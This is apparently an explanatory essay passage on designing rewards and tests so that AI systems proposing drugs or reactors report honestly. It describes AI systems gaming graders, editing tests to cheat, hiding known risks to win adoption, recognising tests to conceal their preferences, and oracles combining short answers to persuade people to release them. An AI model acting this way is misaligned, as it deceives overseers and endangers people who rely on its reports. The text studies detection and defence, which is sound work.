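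Hudson's main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and acts alone. But two copies of one model may share blind spots, and could learn to skew their reports in the same direction. Zero-sum scoring also doesn't remove a system's stake in approval itself. Since the company believes the more favourable forecast, a single system that values approval at 0.04 can still gain overall from the same exaggerations as before.

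### Making failures cost something

A simpler approach is to reward the system in proportion to what the company gains or loses. Hudson credits Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) with showing that an expert who is rewarded this way and chooses the action will choose the best one. In the drug example, the system would gain 0.4 points when an approved design works, lose 0.6 when it fails, and get nothing for a rejected one. An approved design that works with probability *p* would score *p* − 0.6 on average. The company needs no results for rejected designs, because those always score zero.

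Suppose a system has a design that works 30% of the time, and it can raise the chance that people implement it from 20% to 50% by persuading them. Under the ordinary reward for a working result, this would raise the system's expected reward from 0.06 to 0.15. Under this reward, the same persuasion would lower it from 0.20 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.06 to 0.50 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.15, so the system does better if people don't implement the design.

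Persuasion still raises the expected reward for a design above break-even. If the design works 70% of the time, the same campaign raises the expected reward from 0.02 to 0.05, whether or not the system tells the truth. The penalty therefore protects the company from bad projects better than it protects an official from pressure over good ones. An outside stake also lowers the system's threshold again. If approval is worth another 0.04 points, the system will push any design with more than a 56% chance of working.

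Hudson objects that the company must put a value on every outcome. A working drug with a serious side effect, or one that helps only some patients, needs its own value, and the system will exploit any value that is too high. The method also fails if the outcome changes what the decision-makers want or what they can report. Symmetric scoring of forecasts avoids these problems because it doesn't require the company to decide which outcomes are good.

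### When a report affects its own verdict

Each of these rules assumes that somebody can say whether the design worked. That may be obvious for a power station, but for a drug, people have to choose a measure, deal with missing patients and interpret a borderline result. A system that writes the trial report can influence all three.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should influence the decision but not the verdict that sets the adviser's payment. In one example, software firms offer to migrate a company's production system. The company may use everything in their proposals to choose a firm. It then judges the winner by evidence such as hidden tests, execution records and later audits, without using the winner's own report.

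Some influence usually remains, and Della Penna calculates how much a company can tolerate. *Leakage*, written *ε*, here has an exact measure. It is the largest difference in the probability of any verdict between the evaluation the company actually uses and a reference evaluation that the adviser's report cannot affect directly. The *margin*, *m*, is the smallest amount an adviser would lose by a dishonest report under the reference evaluation. The *sensitivity*, *L*, is the largest difference in payment that a change of verdict can make. With *v* again standing for the adviser's stake in the decision, honesty is the best policy whenever

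*m* > *v* + 2*Lε*.

(Della Penna uses *γ* for a margin, while Lovén and Tarkoma use it for the weight on approval.)

The factor of 2 is there because leakage can lower the honest adviser's score and raise the dishonest one's at the same time. Suppose a design is equally likely to work or fail, and an adviser earns one point for predicting the reviewer's verdict. If the reviewer is biased and returns "works" 55% of the time, predicting "works" earns 0.55 points on average and predicting "fails" earns 0.45, so a bias of 0.05 creates a gap of 0.10. The example also shows that the measure includes a reviewer's fixed prejudices as well as the effect of the report.

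With a margin of 0.30, a stake of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 1, leakage of 0.05 makes the right-hand side 0.20, so the guarantee of honesty holds. Leakage of 0.15 makes it 0.40, and the guarantee fails. Paying more does not help at that leakage. Doubling every payment doubles the margin to 0.60 but also doubles the sensitivity, so the right-hand side becomes 0.70. With payments ten times as large, the comparison is 3.0 against 3.1. Larger payments can outweigh a stake in the decision only if the margin at the original scale exceeds 2*Lε*. At leakage of 0.12, for example, doubling the payments is enough, because 0.60 exceeds 0.58. This assumes the stake stays fixed, but a supplier's stake grows if its contract grows with the project's budget.

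These figures give less assurance than they seem to, because a margin of 0.30 is very large for a forecast. Under the Brier score, the penalty for overstating a probability by 0.10 is only 0.01. With a stake of 0.10 and leakage of 0.05, the condition rules out only lies with a penalty above 0.20, which means overstating the probability by more than about 0.45. Smaller lies might still be worth telling. The guarantee is more useful for reports with a few distinct answers, such as whether a molecule damaged liver cells, because the company can set a large penalty for every wrong answer.

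The logarithmic score's unlimited penalty made it attractive for setting an approval bar, but it also makes the sensitivity infinite, so the condition fails if there is any leakage. A company would have to cap the penalty, and then there would again be a point at which approval is too valuable for any bar to work.

### Reducing leakage

The company can lower leakage by sending a random share of designs to the reference evaluation. If that share is *s*, leakage falls to (1 − *s*)*ε*. In the failing case above, reducing leakage from 0.15 to below 0.10 requires sending more than a third of designs. If the ordinary evaluation costs $10,000 and the reference evaluation $100,000, the average cost is about $40,000 a design. As with the oracle's hidden answers, the system must not be able to predict or influence which designs are chosen. A smaller share has no guaranteed benefit, since reducing leakage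 from 0.15 to 0.12 still doesn't meet the condition at the original scale of payment.

The company can estimate leakage by varying the system's report while holding the decision and all other evidence fixed, then comparing the verdicts. Della Penna points out that such tests can reveal leakage but cannot prove that little remains. A proof has to come from how the evaluation works, for example from random noise that limits how much any one report can change the chance of any verdict. The noise also makes honest reports harder to reward, which reduces the margin the company is trying to protect.

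Splitting the evaluation into parts is no guarantee either, because two partial verdicts can each look unaffected by the report and still reveal, when combined, whether the adviser deviated from an honest report. Running the adviser and the evaluator as separate calls to the same language model doesn't help much, since they can share biases. Della Penna cites evidence that models used as judges favour text they recognise as their own.

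Teams of advisers raise another problem. Suppose 21 systems vote on whether a molecule is safe, each is right 70% of the time, and the company rewards them all according to how the majority's decision turns out. One system's vote matters only when the other 20 split evenly, which happens about 3% of the time, so it has almost no reason to be careful or honest. Della Penna's alternative is to reward each system for agreeing with the majority of the others, which makes an honest vote worth 0.37 points more than a false one. But this method uses other systems' opinions instead of real results, and it fails if the systems collude or make the same mistakes.

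### When the forecast changes the work

Most of these results concern a report that influences one decision, such as the mayor's choice of venue, where the forecaster cannot change the weather. A system that designs drugs or reactors may talk for years with the people carrying out its designs, and can change how hard they try, which faults they report and whether they persist after a setback. Boutilier mentions earlier research on experts who can alter the outcome after making a forecast, but he leaves them out of his own model. Lovén and Tarkoma consider a single decision about a design whose chance of success is already fixed.

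Rewarding accuracy can then give the system an incentive to undermine its own design, which the ordinary reward for results does not. Suppose a design has a 0.30 chance of working, and a discouraging forecast would demoralise the crew and lower that to 0.10. An honest forecast of 0.30 has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Forecasting 0.10, which discourages the crew and makes the forecast accurate, has an expected loss of 0.09. The system gains 0.12 by doing this, three times the gain from approval in the earlier example. For any design more likely to fail than to work, a small push towards failure improves the expected accuracy score.

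Zero-sum scoring removes this gain only if the rival forecaster knows that the system is influencing the crew. A system that privately discourages the crew can forecast the result better than a rival that doesn't know, and it earns the difference in their scores. Rewarding a system in proportion to the company's gains encourages it to help the crew succeed, which is usually welcome. But it would also reward the system for hiding a hazard if disclosing it might slow the crew down, unless the reward also accounted for the cost of accidents.

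The company can reduce the problem by showing the forecast only to the people who decide whether to proceed and having the crew follow a fixed protocol. That works for a laboratory experiment lasting a few weeks. But a reactor takes years to build, and in that time the crew will learn what the managers think of the design, and the system may have to answer the crew's questions.

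## Letting the system explain its design, and testing whether it still seeks influence

The crew that spends years building a reactor and the regulator who licenses it will both have questions about the design. Doctors need to know which patients should not take a new drug. A company therefore can't prevent persuasion by keeping its system silent. It can restrict the form of the explanation and choose who delivers it, then test whether the system slants what it is still allowed to write.

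### Rules for the explanation

Language models can slant a report without leaving anything out, so requiring the system to list every known risk helps less than expected. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models six facts about a product or policy, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. For each of 160 scenarios, each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and one in a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose employer wanted more families to join a health plan.

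The models included 99.6% of the adverse facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% when they had a goal, but the order and wording changed much more. The share of pairs in which a favourable fact came before an adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and every model's wording shifted towards the goal. One summary described an $8,900 limit on a family's yearly costs as "just $8,900" and a refusal to cover most care outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net".

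Two readers then compared pairs of summaries without knowing which instructions had produced each summary. They called the goal-driven summary more misleading in 28 of 50 judgments on the pairs that the benchmark scored as most distorted, and in 7 of 50 on the least distorted pairs.

A report template should therefore fix the order and wording as well as the contents. For a drug like rentosertib, it could put the change in lung capacity for treated patients beside the change for those on placebo, followed by the number of patients in each group and the length of the trial. Simply telling the system not to slant its report is less effective. When Giannouris and colleagues added such an instruction for two small models, the shift in wording fell by about two thirds.

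The company can also write the warnings itself. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, prepared standard cautions for different kinds of study. The one for animal and laboratory studies warned that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for use in patients. If the type of study automatically determines the warning, the system can't soften it. To convey uncertainty, the template can require the system to state a probability that the design will work, which the company later scores for accuracy.

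Della Penna proposes turning each report into a fixed record of claims in standard form, with the passages that support them, the assumptions behind them and where each item came from. Unsupported persuasive language stays visible to people but doesn't count as official evidence. This protects the verdict that sets the system's reward, but it doesn't protect an investor who reads that language. The company should therefore remove it from anything it sends to implementers. Checking citations also doesn't show whether the system chose its facts fairly, because a summary that quotes only a drug's best result can still cite a good source for it.

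Another option is to have someone else present the design, such as an engineer or a second AI model, who should work from the test results and never see the system's own account. A presenter who saw that account could repeat its slant. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how slant can survive rewriting. The study used 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main measures. One abstract in each pair talked up the treatment and the other reported it plainly. After 22 language models rewrote the abstracts in simple language, three models rated how beneficial each treatment seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract was slanted.

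The models passed the slant on even though many could recognise it when asked. Newer models may do better, but the company can avoid the problem by withholding the slanted text. It should also not reward the presenter for getting the design adopted, since that would give the presenter the same incentive the company removed from the system.

### Very short answers

The strictest rule limits how much the system can say. Besides the oracle whose answers are sometimes hidden, Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose its answer from a list its developers believe is safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Developers who want more general answers can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter messages.

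People read every answer from this kind of oracle, so its forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as the published profit forecasts partly were. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. That permits asking which of these 32 molecules binds TNIK most tightly, but rules out asking which of them will find a backer, because the answer could influence potential backers.

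Several short answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose the developers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They trust each half, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 combinations, and one of them might persuade people to release both oracles. If the developers can only score the two halves together, each oracle gains by supplying its part of the persuasive message.

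Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check and reward the first answer, then shut down the oracle that gave it, before asking for the second. Similarly, if a single oracle answers a series of questions, its reward for each answer must not depend on what happens after later answers, or it could spread a harmful message over the series.

A drug company is less likely to worry about escape, but the same problem arises with ordinary persuasion. Twenty yes-or-no answers can combine in about a million ways. A system that chooses the dose, the patients, the length of the trial and the main measure could give four defensible answers that together make a weak drug look better than it is. Someone therefore has to review the whole trial plan as well as each answer. Very short answers work for choosing between designs but not for explaining them, because an item from a list can't explain a side effect.

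### Testing whether the text moves verdicts

The company can test its reviewers by holding the design fixed and varying the explanation that comes with it. It starts with designs whose quality it knows and prepares three accounts of each: the system's own explanation, a plain one that staff write from the laboratory results, and a deliberately slanted one. It assigns the accounts to reviewers at random and asks every reviewer for the same kind of verdict. No reviewer should see the same design twice.

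If the system's account gets higher scores than the plain one, the system may be swaying the reviewers or may just be explaining the design better, so the company should also compare the scores with the design's known quality. If only the slanted account raises the scores, the reviewers can be persuaded, but the system isn't currently taking advantage of that.

Boutron and colleagues ran three trials of this kind with 900 members of an online community for patients and carers. Each person read a news story about a drug study, either with its original exaggerations or in a version rewritten without them. Readers of the exaggerated versions rated the treatment's chance of helping patients 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The rewritten stories also contained the standard cautions, so the trials don't separate the effect of adding cautions from the effect of removing exaggerations.

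Experts seem harder to sway, but they can still be influenced. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier trial where slanted abstracts raised cancer researchers' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 0.71 points. The researchers also judged the trials with slanted abstracts less rigorous, so being somewhat suspicious didn't fully protect them. The same abstracts had a larger effect on all 22 models that Yun and colleagues tested.

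A company that uses AI models as verifiers should therefore test them too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong answers to maths problems, such as a claim that the judge had always supported this kind of reasoning. All 14 AI judges gave inflated scores in some cases. These sentences raised average scores by up to 8%, and by up to 4.2% for the most resistant judge, GPT-4o.

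These tests need many readings. Boutron and colleagues calculated that 266 readings would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, about one point on their scale. They raised the number to 300 because many people read the same story, so the readings were not fully independent. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many. A company with 20 reviewers could collect 300 readings by giving each reviewer 15 designs, though it would need somewhat more because some reviewers are more generous than others.

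### Testing whether the stated reward changes the report

The company can test whether the system tries to sway people by holding the facts fixed and varying what it tells the system about its reward. The company gives the system a complete file on a design, including one serious risk that the laboratory has confirmed, and asks for a report. In one prompt, the company says that the reward depends on whether investors adopt the design, and in another that it depends on whether independent tests confirm the design's quality.

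Everything else should stay the same, including the system's role. In the experiments by Giannouris and colleagues, the neutral prompt gave the model no institutional role, so the role rather than the goal may have caused some of the change in its summaries. People who don't know which prompt produced a report should then mark whether it omits the risk, makes it hard to find or plays it down.

The company should include both weak and strong designs, because a system that seeks adoption has the most to gain from hiding the risks of weak ones.

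Suppose the company tests 100 weak and 100 strong designs, and the system writes two reports on each, one under each prompt. The counts below are invented.

| Result | Weak designs | Strong designs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk hidden when adoption is rewarded | 34 | 14 |
| Risk hidden when verified quality is rewarded | 16 | 12 |
| Hidden only when adoption is rewarded | 24 | 6 |
| Hidden only when verified quality is rewarded | 6 | 4 |

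For the weak designs, promising a reward for adoption raises the rate of hidden risks by 18 percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the company looks at the 30 weak designs for which only one of the two reports hid the risk. In 24 of them, it was the report written with the promise of a reward, and in 6 it was the other. If the promise made no difference, each case would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 700 tries. For the strong designs, ten such cases split 6 to 4, which could easily be chance.

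These results would suggest that the system hides risks when disclosing them might keep its design from being adopted. The system also hid the risk in 16 of the weak designs even when it was told that only quality counted, which would be a second problem.

If the true rates matched these counts, about 94 weak designs would give a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Using different designs for the two prompts would raise the number needed to about 240. If the two reports still disagreed on 30% of designs, detecting an effect of 9 points instead of 18 would take about 385 designs, and detecting one of 5 points would take about 1,260. Few companies have that many designs with confirmed risks. They can ask for several reports on each design, but ten reports on one design provide less information than one report on each of ten designs.

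A prompt telling the system that adoption earns reward can sound like an instruction to promote its design, so a change in its report might show obedience more than a wish for reward. If the report doesn't change, the system may not have believed the prompt.

### Training the system to believe it

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts are "bound to fail" as a reliable way to measure whether a model seeks reward, because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. They instead trained OpenAI's o3 further on invented documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference. The documents described what the automated grader or another party wanted, but never how AI systems behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

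In early experiments, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the results were ambiguous. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leaders must favour it too, and adopted it. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other, giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether the grader or the developer wanted a feature. The measure is

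gap = rate(grader wants it, developer doesn't) − rate(developer wants it, grader doesn't),

where each rate is how often that copy's work shows the feature. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that sides with the grader has a large positive gap. This is the gap that widened from 16 to 78 points between the early and late versions of o3 in the promise-breaking test, with about 300 samples behind each rate. A second honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, also showed a much larger gap in the late version.

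Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the copy trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

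They then tried two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This agrees with Redwood's earlier observation that Kimi learned to seek reward more slowly.

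A drug company could train one copy of its system to believe that the scorer rewards adoption while the managers want every risk disclosed, and another copy to believe the reverse. Both would then report on the same weak designs. If the first copy hid many more risks than the second, the system would be following the scorer. If both hid many, the difference between them would be small, but the system might be pursuing adoption regardless of who wanted it, or it might just have a habit of overselling. The company should look at how often each copy hides risks as well as the difference between them. The test also requires training the model, which customers with only prompt access may be unable to do.

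### Seeking adoption after training under a safe criterion

A company should run these tests even if it has never rewarded adoption, because a learned goal can differ from the reward that produced it. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of going to the coin. They also mention a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

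Something similar could happen under a design-based criterion. In much of the human writing that a language model learns from, good designs are the ones that win approval. A system rewarded only for verified quality might therefore come to aim at approval. If it had no contact with investors or regulators during training, nothing would reveal that it was aiming at approval rather than quality. Once the company let it answer an investor's questions, it could start trying to win the investor over.

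A system might instead learn to aim at whatever its scorer rewards. It would then behave well as long as it believed somebody was scoring quality, but when deployed without a scorer, it might treat the investor's approval as the new score. Further training may not fix this, because a system caught hiding risks might learn only that its scorer now checks for hidden risks.

A prompt can also supply the goal. The models in the *JANUS* experiments slanted their summaries because of one sentence about what an employer wanted, with no reward for doing so. The agents in the incidents involving code maintainers also got their tasks from prompts. The company should therefore test the system with the prompts that its sales, regulatory and engineering staff use, and retest it when those prompts change.

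### What a clean result leaves open

A system that recognises the test can pass it without being honest. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another treated the stated preference as a trap. A system that wanted to win over investors would have the same reason to disclose every risk during a test, and its reports would look just like those of an honest system.

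The company can make tests harder to recognise by using real design files and mixing the tests with ordinary work. Instilling beliefs through training also helps, but Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may notice the change and hide their true preferences.

The test can also fail for technical reasons. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and in complex tasks their models often failed to recall what they had learned. They acknowledge that if the method found no reward seeking in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model did not seek reward or the method had not worked. A company can partly guard against this by first testing a copy that it has deliberately trained to hide risks. If the test fails to catch that copy, a pass by the original model is very weak evidence that it does not seek influence.

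Even a good test can miss rare behaviour. If none of 100 reports hides a risk, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 reports with no failures. These figures apply only to the kind of report tested, so they are little guide to how a system would behave if it exchanged emails with the same official for a year and learned which arguments that official finds convincing.

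The company can only plant risks that it already knows about. A system may notice a flaw that the laboratory missed and leave it out of its report, and no one marking the report would know. The company can keep the system's notes and calculations and compare them with its reports whenever a later trial or inspection finds a problem. But by then people have already relied on the report, so the fixed template and the independent checks have to stay in place even after a clean result.
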